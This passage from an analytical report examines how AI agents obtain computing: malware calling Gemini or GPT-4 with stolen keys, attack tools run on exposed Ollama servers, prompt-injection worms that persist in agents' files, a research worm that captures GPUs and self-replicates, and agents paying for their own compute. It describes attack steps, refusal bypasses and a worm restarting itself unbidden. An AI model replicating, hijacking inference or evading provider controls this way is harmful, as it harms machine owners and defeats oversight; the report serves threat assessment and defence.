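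A provider can disable malware by accident. MalTerminal, another program on Fishbein's list, used a built-in key to have GPT-4 write ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. It called an OpenAI interface that has since been retired, so it would no longer work even with a valid key. PROMPTFLUX was less vulnerable to such changes because it requested the latest version of its Gemini model.

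Fishbein and Eran Segal, a researcher at Kodem Security, tested how many leaked keys still worked. They searched VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files people upload, and found 647 different keys for AI services. Only three still worked, all of them Gemini keys that developers had left in Android apps. Fishbein thinks providers probably search VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them automatically, but many of the files were old enough for the keys to have been replaced already. Most of the files were ordinary apps, so the test can't show how long a key lasts inside malware.

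One way attackers can reduce their dependence on a single API key is to use the model only briefly. HONESTCUE, malware described in the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, sends Gemini a fixed prompt, receives source code and runs it directly in memory, leaving no file for antivirus software to find. That code then downloads another piece of malware. Revoking the key after this download is too late to protect that computer. Google believes one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE, so it is weak evidence of a working criminal operation.

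PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor discovered by the security company ESET that gives an attacker continuing access to a device, needs the model for longer. According to the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, PROMPTSPY converts the phone's screen layout into text and sends it to Gemini with a goal. Gemini returns an action and a screen position, and the malware simulates the tap or swipe. ESET first reported PROMPTSPY using this method to keep the malicious app pinned in the list of recent apps.

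PROMPTSPY is much closer to an agent, because the model chooses actions based on what is on the screen. The operators can also send it a new Gemini key from their control server, so revoking one key interrupts the malware only until they supply another. Defenders would have to keep finding the keys or cut the phones off from the server. Google says it disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware in its Play store, but it doesn't identify any victims.

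QUIETVAULT, a program that steals GitHub and npm access tokens, takes a third approach and has been used on real victims. It looks for AI command-line tools already installed on the infected computer and prompts them to search for more secrets. It doesn't need its own API key because the tools are normally logged in to the victim's account. Revoking that account's access stops the search on that computer but not on other infected ones.

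### Model servers that need no key

An attacker needs no key to use an exposed model server, a privately run server that anyone on the internet can use because its owner set no login. Many of these servers use Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Ollama has no password and normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting lets other machines connect, which is useful in an office or at home but may also open the server to the whole internet.

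The most widely quoted count of Ollama hosts comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. The study found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Those hosts were never all available at once. About 36% appeared in only one observation, while a stable group of around 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The researchers identified 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time on average, so around 4,350 of them would be online at a typical moment. These smaller figures are better estimates of how many hosts an attacker could use from one day to the next.

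SentinelLABS found that the most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and the 1-to-3-billion and 4-to-7-billion ranges were each nearly as common. Most models were compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, so an 8-to-14-billion-parameter model would need 4 to 7 GB of memory for its parameters. An ordinary gaming computer can hold that, but these models are less than half the size of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta designed to run agents.

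More than 48% of the hosts advertised support for tools. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, because a server connected to company systems might carry out an outsider's commands. To support an attacker's own agent, the server only has to return a correctly formatted request to use a tool, which the framework on the attacker's machine can then run.

Ollama is only one of the programs that people leave open. Fishbein scanned about 4,500 hosts running eleven kinds of AI software and found open servers of every kind. Open hosts running ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video, had a total of about 4.3 TB of GPU memory, including cards made for data centres. But a stranger who can only submit image jobs to these hosts can't use them to run an agent.

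### Why nobody gets a bill

Unlike a provider's service, a model on the owner's own GPU is not metered, so thousands of stolen calls produce no invoice, spending alert or monthly cap. The owner pays for the electricity. For example, a 300-watt graphics card running all day uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1.08 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone who already uses the card for games or their own model could easily miss the extra cost.

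Renting the server doesn't necessarily make the theft more visible. Of the hosts SentinelLABS found, 32% were at the largest cloud companies, where customers typically rent machines by the hour. If the machine is on all day anyway, a stranger using the model doesn't change the rent. The owner might notice a busy processor or slower answers, but an owner who hasn't realised that the server is public probably isn't watching its logs either.

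When someone uses an exposed gateway to a paid service, the owner of the API key is billed. About 24% of the LocalAI hosts in Fishbein's scan held working keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that anyone could use through the gateway. In Operation Bizarre Bazaar, resellers sold access to exposed servers as well as to paid accounts.

Fishbein considers open servers the most durable source of free inference, because there is no key to revoke. Her evidence that these servers lack controls is stronger than her evidence that access lasts. A server can disappear when its owner turns off the computer, installs a firewall or gets a new internet address, and more than a third of the hosts in SentinelLABS's survey appeared only once.

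### An automated attack tool on an exposed server

In June 2026, Sysdig observed someone using an exposed Ollama server to run an automated attack tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes the attack's stages. The tool first identified the software on a target and matched it to known security flaws. It then had the model design a test for each flaw, search captured files for passwords and choose the next step towards full control of the machine. A controlling program repeated these stages until it could run commands on the target.

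The tool sent its full instructions with each request, so Sysdig could read almost its entire design. In one version, the model could only propose attacks, and a separate program checked whether they had worked. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable model, because the tool doesn't rely on the model's output to determine whether it has broken in. The instructions also told the model not to follow any commands it found on the target, in case the target's owner had planted them.

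The tool used the server for about eight and a half hours on 12 June and another six and a half hours on 14 June. During the first session, its developer was still adding stages and rewriting instructions. The second session began with those changes in place.

Every target Sysdig saw was on a private network. The targets included two made-up applications and addresses of the kind used by HackTheBox, a site where people practise breaking into computers. Clark says the developer's intentions are unclear and that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, though using somebody else's server without permission was still theft. He doesn't report how often the attacks worked. The case shows that somebody ran a highly automated attack tool on stolen inference, but it doesn't show that the tool harmed anyone outside a test.

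Some of the tool's requests were for commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server doesn't offer. Clark concludes that the operator took a tool built to work with several providers and pointed it at a free server. Other requests were for open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

Zenity Labs, a security research team, caught a similar tool being used against a real target. The team had set up decoy servers running Ollama and LiteLLM, and on 20 March 2026 someone sent one of them the instructions for Strix, an AI agent that tests websites for security flaws. The instructions included orders never to ask for permission and to expect an investigation to take at least 2,000 steps. The operator then aimed the agent at a well-known French auction site and repeatedly told it to try again. Zenity blocked the attempt before the agent could finish.

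The day before, two other operators had connected agents to Zenity's decoys. One sent descriptions of 150 hacking tools from a framework called HexStrike AI but named no target. The other used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with instructions that discouraged refusals, but sent only test messages such as "hello". Both seem to have been checking whether the free model would work.

The Strix instructions alone were 140,000 characters, or about 35,000 tokens at four characters per token. Running 2,000 steps with calls of the light agent's size would cost $440 on Opus 5.5, but only $11 on Haiku 5.5. An attacker who is willing to use a small model therefore doesn't save much money by stealing access to one. Avoiding a provider's identity checks, filters and logs may matter more to the attacker. But a small exposed server might not have enough memory for such long prompts, or might respond too slowly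 to complete thousands of steps.

The attacker isn't completely hidden either, because the agent's framework resends its background with every call, and whoever runs the server can read the agent's instructions, tools and target. Zenity recommends looking for unusually long requests and large collections of tools. That works only if the owner is looking, and in both of these investigations security researchers happened to be watching the server.

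### Automated attacks on real victims

The clearest example of a large attack became public in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder, probably motivated by money, who broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up a group of agents there. The agents collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

The intruder built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The agents had ready-made text files describing how to scan for targets and collect credentials. According to ITPro, the intruder planned, built and carried out the campaign within the six hours. The system fixed its own problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. Its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses.

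Google nevertheless said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets. The two statements are compatible if a fully autonomous attack has to include choosing the goal and gaining initial access. In this case, a person broke into the cloud account and supplied the plan, and the agents did most of the work that followed.

The victim's cloud account provided the machines and internet connection, but SiliconANGLE doesn't report whose account was used to run the model. The intruder could have used a stolen key, a paid subscription or a free account. The case is therefore weak evidence that stolen inference powered the agents, though it is strong evidence that agents can attack at scale with little supervision. Some of the credentials the agents collected might have given access to more models, but SiliconANGLE doesn't break them down by type.

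In May, Google had reported another automated attack, in which a suspected Chinese group used Strix and HexStrike against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike ran with a memory system that stored earlier findings about the target, which the agent could use to choose its next tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group says these frameworks could search for weaknesses with minimal human oversight. It doesn't say which model the attackers used or who paid for it.

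The backdoor in Google's November report comes closest to combining stolen access with independent action. The intruder who installed it also ran agents and public reverse proxies on access stolen from a victim. According to TechRadar, the backdoor sent its instructions to a language model, which reasoned through them, and then ran commands on the machine where it was installed. An operator could therefore give it a general task without writing each command.

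The intruder had plenty of stolen model access, so the backdoor probably used some of it, but TechRadar doesn't confirm this. It also doesn't report how many copies there were, how long they ran or how often a person sent them instructions. These details matter because a single backdoor that waits for orders is very different from a large population of agents that choose their own tasks.

The table compares the cases by how much the software did without human help, whether attackers used it on real victims, and who paid for the model.

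| Case | What ran without a person | Used on real victims | Who paid for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX, 2025 | Requests for new code to hide the malware | No, experimental | Unknown |
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Writing and running commands for a fixed task | Yes, in Ukraine | Disputed |
| QUIETVAULT, 2025 | Searching one computer for secrets | Yes | Probably the victim |
| HONESTCUE, 2025 | Writing code to load more malware | None known | Unknown |
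| PROMPTSPY, 2026 | Choosing taps and swipes on a phone | None named | Unknown |
| Strix on Zenity's decoy, March 2026 | Planned attack of 2,000 or more steps | Attempted but blocked | The decoy's owner |
| Sysdig's case, June 2026 | Most stages of an attack | No, private test targets | The server's owner |
| Google's case, September 2026 | Scanning, collecting credentials and fixing problems | Yes | Not reported |
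| Google's backdoor, November 2026 | Turning instructions into commands | Yes, apparently | Not reported, possibly a victim |

Attackers have already run automated attack tools on stolen inference and used agents against real victims, but the evidence that they have done both in the same attack is much weaker. QUIETVAULT comes close, but it performed only a narrow search, and people carried out the larger attack. The evidence may be limited partly because investigators working from the victim's side usually see an agent's actions but not its model calls, while the owner of an exposed server sees the calls but may never learn about the victim.

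### Worms that spread between existing agents

An attacker can also use agents that other people have set up. A text worm spreads through messages or documents containing instructions that an agent mistakes for part of its task. Researchers studied these worms in 2026, first with AgentWorm in March and then across several agent platforms in May.

OpenClaw's design shows how such a worm could work. An agent reads an infected email or web page, follows the hidden instructions and copies them into one of its files. The framework includes those files in later calls, so the instructions outlast the original message. At a later heartbeat, the agent sends the text to other agents it can contact. If they follow it too, the worm spreads without installing a program or copying a model.

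Each infected agent already has a model and an account that its owner pays for. This avoids PROMPTFLUX's problem of relying on a single key, because revoking one account stops only the agents that use it. The owners also have a reason to keep paying, because their agents may still be doing useful work.

The extra cost could be very small. If the worm added 500 tokens to every call, a light agent on Opus 5.5 would send 24,000 more tokens a day. This would cost about 10 cents and raise its owner's bill by less than 1%. Ten additional calls a day to contact others would add another $2.20, which an owner is more likely to notice. Heavy use for spam or hacking would cost even more.

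Criminals have started targeting the files that AI tools read. SiliconANGLE reports that a group called UNC6780 used a program to place files in coding agents' hidden project folders. The group also published altered versions of software that connects agents to tools, and put malicious code into projects that coding agents download. These attacks relied on ordinary malware and poisoned software rather than a worm that passes from agent to agent by text, but they give attackers access to the places where such a worm would need to store its instructions.

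A text worm can spread only if the model follows its instructions at every step. A well-trained model may detect the attack, and a framework can require the owner's approval before the agent edits its files or sends a message. The worm will die out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. Many personal agents communicate mainly with their owners, so they have few other agents to infect.

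A provider could search its traffic for the worm's text, as it could for the instructions of a self-copying agent, but rewording could hide either one. If it found the infected agents, it would have to decide whether to close the accounts of paying customers who had done nothing wrong. It could block calls containing the text instead, but the owners would still have to remove the worm from their agents' files. Restoring an agent from a backup made after the infection would restore the worm too.

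## Running open-weight models on captured GPUs

An attacker who takes over a machine with a suitable GPU can run an open-weight model there, and no provider has to approve the model's calls. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm to spread this way and released it on an isolated test network.

### A worm that plans each attack

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it exploits will stop it. Guan and colleagues' worm examines each machine it finds and uses an open-weight model to work out how to break in. If an attack fails, the model tries something else. The worm installs a copy of the model on each captured machine that has a suitable GPU. Captured machines without one run only the agent's program and send their queries to a machine that has one.

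The researchers used an open-weight model published in 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, without further training. They withheld the worm's code and parts of its design, and left out features that would have helped it hide.

Models of this size easily lose track of long tasks, so the framework divides each attack into stages, checks that one stage has succeeded before allowing the next, and looks up information about known flaws. The model kept making errors when it tried to install copies of the worm. Guan and colleagues therefore wrote tools for most of that job and left the model to handle unexpected problems.

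The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices such as a camera and a printer. Five stood in for machines with GPUs. The researchers planted at least one security flaw in each machine. They ran the worm 15 times for seven days, starting each run with a single agent and giving no human help.

| Result | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
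|---|---|---|
| The worm identified the planted flaw | 31.3 | 94.8% |
| It took over the machine with administrator rights | 23.1 | 70.0% |
| It started a copy of itself there | 20.4 | 61.8% |

In Guan and colleagues' runs, the worm exploited an average of 23.1 of 33 machines, or 70.0% of the network. They write 73.8%, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure. It matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of machines whose flaw the worm had identified. The averages slightly understate what the worm could do, though, because a setup error made one of the GPU machines impossible to break into in ten of the 15 runs.

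The worm reached about five generations of copies on average, and seven in two of the runs. Only 44% of attempts to exploit a flaw worked. Most failures occurred because the model chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm succeeded largely because other copies then tried the same machine. Success rates varied by machine, from 15 out of 15 attempts on one to 1 out of 54 on another.

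The worm could also use information published after its model was trained. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and the worm took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three, it had a document with public attack instructions. The worm had to adapt those instructions to its target, which is much easier than discovering a new flaw.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of model calls. Mirai spread much faster because its bots only had to try passwords from a short list.

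### Where the model ran

In the 15 main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network, not on captured machines. Guan and colleagues used a pool because they had only 30 GPUs, the equivalent of two per run. When the worm took over a GPU machine, it started extra copies of itself, but those copies still used the pool.

The copies passed their questions back through the chain of infected machines to the first one, which sent them to the pool. Guan and colleagues say the worm has no single point of failure because its copies can switch to another GPU machine if one goes offline. But in the main runs, turning off the pool would have stopped every copy from planning new attacks.

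The researchers tested captured GPUs separately. They attached real GPUs to the five machines and gave the worm the administrator passwords. In 22 of 32 attempts, the worm installed the model and started a copy of itself that used the model. Installing the agent's program without the model worked in 30 of 32 attempts.

Together, the two experiments give a rough idea of whether the worm could have supplied its own computing. It took over an average of 3.7 GPU machines per run, based on the results for individual machines. If it had installed the model on 68.8% of them, it would have had about 2.6 working GPUs, slightly more than its share of the pool. It would still have needed outside GPUs until it captured its first one.

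This makes a self-sufficient worm plausible on the test network, but the main runs didn't demonstrate one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) warns against treating separate evidence for each step of an attack as evidence for the whole sequence.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the whole sequence on easier targets in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave one instruction to an agent on a rented GPU machine in Canada. The agent broke into a machine in the United States, copied its model there and started a new agent. That agent did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next agent to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after that instruction.

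Every target had a suitable GPU, one simple flaw and no defences, and the agents already knew where to find it. The researchers had also stored login details where the flaw would expose them, a setup they say is rare in real web applications.

### What a model on one GPU can do

Air and colleagues repeated the first step with ten different models. In this step, a model breaks into one machine and installs a working model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The researchers used the Claude and GPT models through APIs. These models can't copy their own parameters, so their task was to install a Qwen model instead.

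| Model | Where it ran | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One GPU | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One GPU | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One GPU | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two GPUs | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | API | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | API | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | API | 12 of 36 | 33% |
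| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | API | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | API | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | API | 29 of 36 | 81% |

Qwen3.6-27B did better than every closed model tested that was released before February 2026. On this task, the best single-GPU model was therefore only a few months behind the closed models, although Opus 4.6 succeeded more than twice as often. The samples are small, so the true success rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

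Leaving out refusals also makes GPT-5.4 look more useful to an attacker than it was. It refused 46 of its 82 runs. With refusals counted, it completed 15% of its runs, compared with 27% for Qwen3.6-27B.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found a sharper divide between models. It asked them to write a program that would let a language model copy itself, and counted a success only if a copy of the copy worked. Five leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models the researchers ran on their own hardware succeeded. Those models had up to 30 billion parameters, so size alone may not explain the failures. The researchers had also compressed them to 4 bits per parameter, which can make a model less accurate.

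Failure on this test would matter more for an agent trying to escape by itself than for a human-designed worm, because the designer can write the copying program in advance, as Guan and colleagues did. Neither test measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones at other work. Earning money or managing accounts for weeks requires abilities that a one-hour break-in doesn't test.

### What another infection costs

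Guan and colleagues claim that the attacker's marginal cost, the cost of infecting one more machine, is zero. But in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet*, Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers, says only that the cost would drop to "nearly zero".

Renting two GPUs for seven days (336 GPU-hours) at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $672 per run, or about $33 for each machine that ended up running a copy of the worm. If the worm uses captured GPUs, their owners pay for the computing instead of the attacker.

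But the attacker doesn't save much. If each target takes 500 calls of the light agent's size, those calls would cost $110 on Opus 5.5 but only $2.75 on Haiku 5.5, which is probably the fairer comparison for a model that fits on one GPU. Many attackers could afford a worm this small, so avoiding providers' checks may matter more to them than saving money, as with exposed model servers.

Each newly captured machine without a GPU also adds requests to the GPUs that the other copies of the worm already use. In the laboratory pool, one GPU could handle about three or six requests at once, depending on its type. The 2.6 GPUs in the estimate above could therefore handle roughly 8 to 16 requests at once, shared among about 20 copies.

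A larger network could have many more copies per GPU. If the worm infected the same share of a 1,000-machine network with only one suitable GPU, more than 600 copies would have to share three to six places. Each new infection would add nothing to the attacker's bill but would slow all the other copies.

The GPU pool stayed the same size however many machines the worm captured. This may be one reason why the worm in the main runs spread at a steady rate at first and then slowed, instead of accelerating as it gained copies. Guan and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to the small network and the difficult machines that remained.

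An attacker who runs a worm on a captured GPU also gives up other ways to make money from it, such as mining cryptocurrency or selling model access. A criminal who wants quick income might prefer either of those.

### How many GPUs a worm could capture

Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, and that most of them have enough memory to run the worm's model. They based the shipment figure on NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, which they put at $472 billion, and reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million GPUs. The true number may be lower, because some of the revenue came from networking equipment.

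The number of GPUs shipped is a poor guide to how many a worm could reach, because many are in large clusters whose operators employ security teams and restrict outside access. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs. They think the main obstacle to this kind of replication is probably finding such servers that an agent can reach and break into. Neither they nor Guan and colleagues count suitable GPUs outside data centres.

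The open image-generation servers in Fishbein's scan had about 4.3 TB of GPU memory in total, equivalent to 54 GPUs with 80 GB each. The scan covered only a sample of servers, so the internet as a whole has more, but 54 is tiny compared with the 600,000 devices in Mirai.

A shortage of GPUs could make a worm die out even where ordinary machines are easy to infect. Matsuoka describes how to calculate the spread of an infection between two groups that behave differently. Applied to machines with and without GPUs, the calculation needs four averages:

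- a, the number of new GPU machines that each captured GPU machine infects
- b, the number of new ordinary machines that each captured GPU machine infects
- c, the number of new GPU machines that each captured ordinary machine infects
- d, the number of new ordinary machines that each captured ordinary machine infects

The long-run growth from one generation of infections to the next is

growth factor = (a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)) ÷ 2.

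The worm keeps spreading if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For example, if a is 0.5, b is 4, c is 0.2 and d is 0.3, the factor is 1.3 and each generation is 30% larger than the last. If GPU machines were a tenth as common, a would fall to 0.05 and c to 0.02. This would lower the factor to about 0.48, making each generation roughly half the size of the last. These inputs are illustrative, and real values would depend on the network.

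Smaller models would give a worm many more potential hosts. Air and colleagues say Qwen3.6-27B can run on consumer hardware, but they tested it on an 80 GB data-centre GPU. Its parameters take up 54 GB at 16 bits each, which is too much for a 32 GB gaming card. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 13.5 GB, which would fit. An attacker using captured gaming computers would therefore need a compressed version, which might be less capable than the one Air and colleagues tested.

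### What real defences would change

Guan and colleagues made their test network easy to attack. Every machine had an exploitable flaw and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus or other software to detect or block intruders. On a real network, the worm would also spend time on machines it couldn't break into. If only one in ten had an exploitable flaw, it might have to examine ten for each one it captured. Dividing the network into sections that can't freely communicate would slow it further.

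Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that a worm is harder to spread on real company networks than in a laboratory because real networks are messy. He expects attackers to use AI for individual parts of an attack first. Mike Wilkes, his counterpart at Aikido Security, assumes that attackers are already working on similar tools but offers no example. Horwitz's view deserves some weight because a security company has little to gain from playing down a threat.

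A worm that runs its own model is also easier to detect than Mirai was. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, a new model server and network scanning as signs. The largest model in their test took up about 119 GB, which is a lot of data to copy unnoticed. An owner who already uses the GPU would probably notice sooner, because a model that fills most of its memory leaves little room for other work.

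But companies that work with AI move large models and run GPUs at full load every day, so these signs don't prove that anything is wrong. Air and colleagues put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Guan and colleagues' runs lasted only seven days and didn't include concealment, which an attacker could add.

Defenders would have to remove every copy. In one run, Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread rapidly. After 80 hours they stopped every copy except one they had missed, which spread through the network again. They excluded this run from their results. In two other cases, the worm arranged for the machine to restart it if someone stopped it, without being told to.

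Defenders may do best to start with the GPU machines. Disconnecting all of them would leave the copies on other machines running but unable to plan new attacks, unless those copies could use a model elsewhere, such as on a GPU machine outside the company.

### Control without a model provider

Guan and colleagues also claim that providers' safety controls, such as refusing or rate-limiting requests, are "structurally irrelevant" to the worm. This is correct for controls that depend on an account, because the worm never calls a commercial model. The developer of the open-weight model it runs can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

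A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but this is a weak barrier. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of Air and colleagues' runs against the first target and in none against the second. The researchers could sometimes avoid a refusal by describing the attack as a competition or a safety test. An attacker can also train the model further so that it no longer refuses.

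Cloud companies and model hosts still have some control over these agents. Many suitable GPUs belong to cloud and rental companies, which can shut down or disconnect a machine once they know it is infected. All four machines in Air and colleagues' international test came from such companies. Some of the agents also downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the previous machine. Hugging Face could block such a download if it recognised the infected machine, but the agent could then copy the model directly instead.

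Providers' controls would matter again if a worm also used stolen accounts. Guan and colleagues prevented their worm from using any API keys or cloud computing it found, but note that a future worm could use both. It could send its hardest queries to a leading commercial model and the rest to captured GPUs. If the provider revoked the keys, the worm would have to rely on a weaker model but could keep spreading.

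## Whether an agent could pay for its own computing

An agent with its own income could buy computing like any other customer for as long as people paid it, and use any surplus to start copies of itself. It wouldn't need stolen credentials, a hijacked GPU or an owner who had forgotten about the bill.

### The break-even condition

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent as economically self-funded once its expected revenue covers its running costs, including inference, storage and API charges. For an agent on a rented server, this means

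net income a day > inference cost a day + hosting cost a day.

Net income is what the agent keeps after platform fees, refunds and currency conversion. An agent with savings can get through a bad week, so it only has to meet the condition on average.

If a small virtual server costs 20 cents a day, a light agent has to earn $10.76 a day on Opus 5.5 to pay for its own computing, or $2.55 with caching. On Haiku 5.5 with caching it needs 27 cents, most of which pays for the server. A continuous agent has to earn $633.80 a day on Opus 5.5, $141.32 with caching, or $4.38 on Haiku 5.5 with caching.

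An agent that makes 48 calls a day can't do much work, so the light agent's target is harder to meet than it looks. Finding customers, writing bids and correcting mistakes all take calls too. Even without hosting costs, an agent on Opus 5.5 with caching has to earn an average of at least 4.9 cents per call, counting the calls that bring in no money.

An agent that only breaks even can keep running but can't pay for more copies of itself. Segerie (2024) made a simple argument for growth in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. If a GPU costs $1 an hour to rent and an agent can reliably earn that much without help, the number of agents could grow roughly exponentially, although he expected it to level off eventually.

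To pay for copies of itself, an agent needs to earn more than its own running costs. A light agent on Opus 5.5 with caching that earned twice its costs would save $2.55 a day, enough after 30 days to cover a copy's first month. If every copy did equally well, one agent would become about 4,000 in a year.

The copies would probably not do equally well, because they would be selling the same services to the same customers. The largest population that a market can support is

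number of agents = total net income a day ÷ daily cost of one agent.

Customers who spent $10,000 a day would support about 3,900 of these agents, however skilled each one was. A commenter on Segerie's essay added that ordinary companies would run similar agents for profit. Their competition would lower the price of the work, or raise the price of computing, until an agent working for itself had almost no margin.

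### Agents set up to fund themselves

Automaton, an open-source project from Conway Research that attracted attention in early 2026, builds the break-even condition into its software. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, a scheduled process called the heartbeat checks the agent's wallet balance and its tasks. The agent cuts its spending when the balance runs low and stops running when the balance reaches zero.

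Conway also runs a cloud service for these agents, and its founder, Sigil Wen, has said he bought more servers for it. An agent that uses this service can buy computing without a person opening an account, but Conway can still switch off the server.

The figures for Automaton come from its promoter, Sigil Wen. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that thousands of agents were already running on their own and using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they tried to make money from prediction markets and online software. That figure doesn't show what they earned. An agent running continuously on Opus 5.5 at full price would take more than a day and a half to spend $1,000 on inference, so agents that spend it in minutes need a very high income to break even.

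Other projects try to fund agents through tokens, which are units of cryptocurrency that anyone can create and sell. Pandey's *Meet the Agents That Pay for Their Own Compute* describes Bankr, where an agent launches a token and pays for inference from a fee on each trade. It also includes an interview with Aaron Elijah Mars about MiroShark, a service that software can pay for directly, without an API key or an account.

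At an illustrative 1% fee, a light agent on Opus 5.5 with caching would need about $235 of trading a day to cover its calls, and a continuous agent would need about $14,100. The fees come from people speculating on the token, so the agent doesn't have to do anything useful to receive them, and the income stops when those people lose interest. The interview is promotional and doesn't establish that any agent has covered its costs this way.

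Autonomys, a company that sells storage for AI agents, describes an agent that pays for its computing from donations. Users send a dollar-linked cryptocurrency to its wallet, and the agent automatically buys more computing when its credit runs low. The wallet's private keys stay inside a sealed virtual machine where nobody can read them. The example shows that software can handle the payment, which is easier than earning enough to break even.

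*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network of file-sharing servers that use Bitcoin to buy more servers. A person starts the first one, and after that only inherited economic settings control the network. Before a full launch, the researchers ran the servers' real code on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market. The test is evidence that a program can automate buying and copying servers, but a replica market can't show that real customers would pay enough to keep the network growing. An AI agent would also have to pay for its model.

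An agent that pays its own bills may still not be independent. *VET Your Agent* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is nominal if whoever runs the host can override it, impersonate it or change its output. One framework the paper reviews, GAME, lets people own shares in an agent through tokens but leaves the operator in control of what the agent runs.

### One agent's attempt at gig work

The most detailed account of an agent's earnings is *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post by samiopenlife written in the name of an agent called Sami. According to the post, Sami had a budget of $30 a day for inference, and its only income was $50 from one client, who paid Sami in the second week to build a bot.

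Sami then tried five other ways to find work or readers. The publishing site dev.to banned Sami's account after about 30 days of regular posts, and Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, suspended another. Neither gave a reason. A third site, Qiita, restricted how often Sami could post. On NEAR Agent Market, a marketplace for AI agents, clients rejected all its bids, and a listing on a similar site called ClawGig produced no jobs. By the time of the post, Sami was asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays. Sami would have to sell six copies a day, before fees, to cover its budget.

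Nobody has independently verified these figures. The total spending is exactly 79 times $30, so it may be the sum of the daily allowances and not a measured bill. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and that only Sami survived. At $30 a day, $600 would last 20 days. Either someone gave Sami more money, in which case it wasn't self-employed, or at least one of the accounts is wrong.

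The post is more believable than the promoters' claims in that it reports a failure. It also gives a price for a job, which makes the break-even condition easier to picture. The figures in the table include the 20 cents a day for hosting, except Sami's, which is the budget given in the post.

| Agent | Running cost for 30 days | $50 jobs needed in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Light, Haiku 5.5 with caching | $8 | 0.2 |
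| Light, Opus 5.5 with caching | $77 | 1.5 |
| Continuous, Haiku 5.5 with caching | $131 | 2.6 |
| Sami | $900 | 18 |
| Continuous, Opus 5.5 with caching | $4,240 | 85 |

Sami's single payment would have kept the cheapest light agent running for about six months. So the experiment shows that this agent couldn't support a budget of $30 a day, but it doesn't rule out an agent paying for itself. But a light agent on Haiku might never have won the job or finished it.

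Sami's main problem was finding customers, and cheaper inference wouldn't have solved it. The account bans also show that websites can limit an agent's income without knowing which model it uses or where it runs.

### Failed work and the cost of checking it

An agent that finds a customer also has to finish the job. Long jobs cost more than short ones because they take more calls and because the agent is more likely to fail and have to start again.

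In 2025, Toby Ord suggested that a model's chance of success halves each time a task grows by a fixed length, as if there were a constant risk of failure at every moment. If T is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, then

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ T).

Gus Hamilton reanalysed the same test results and found that the risk may fall as the task goes on. His version adds an exponent, k:

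chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ T)^k).

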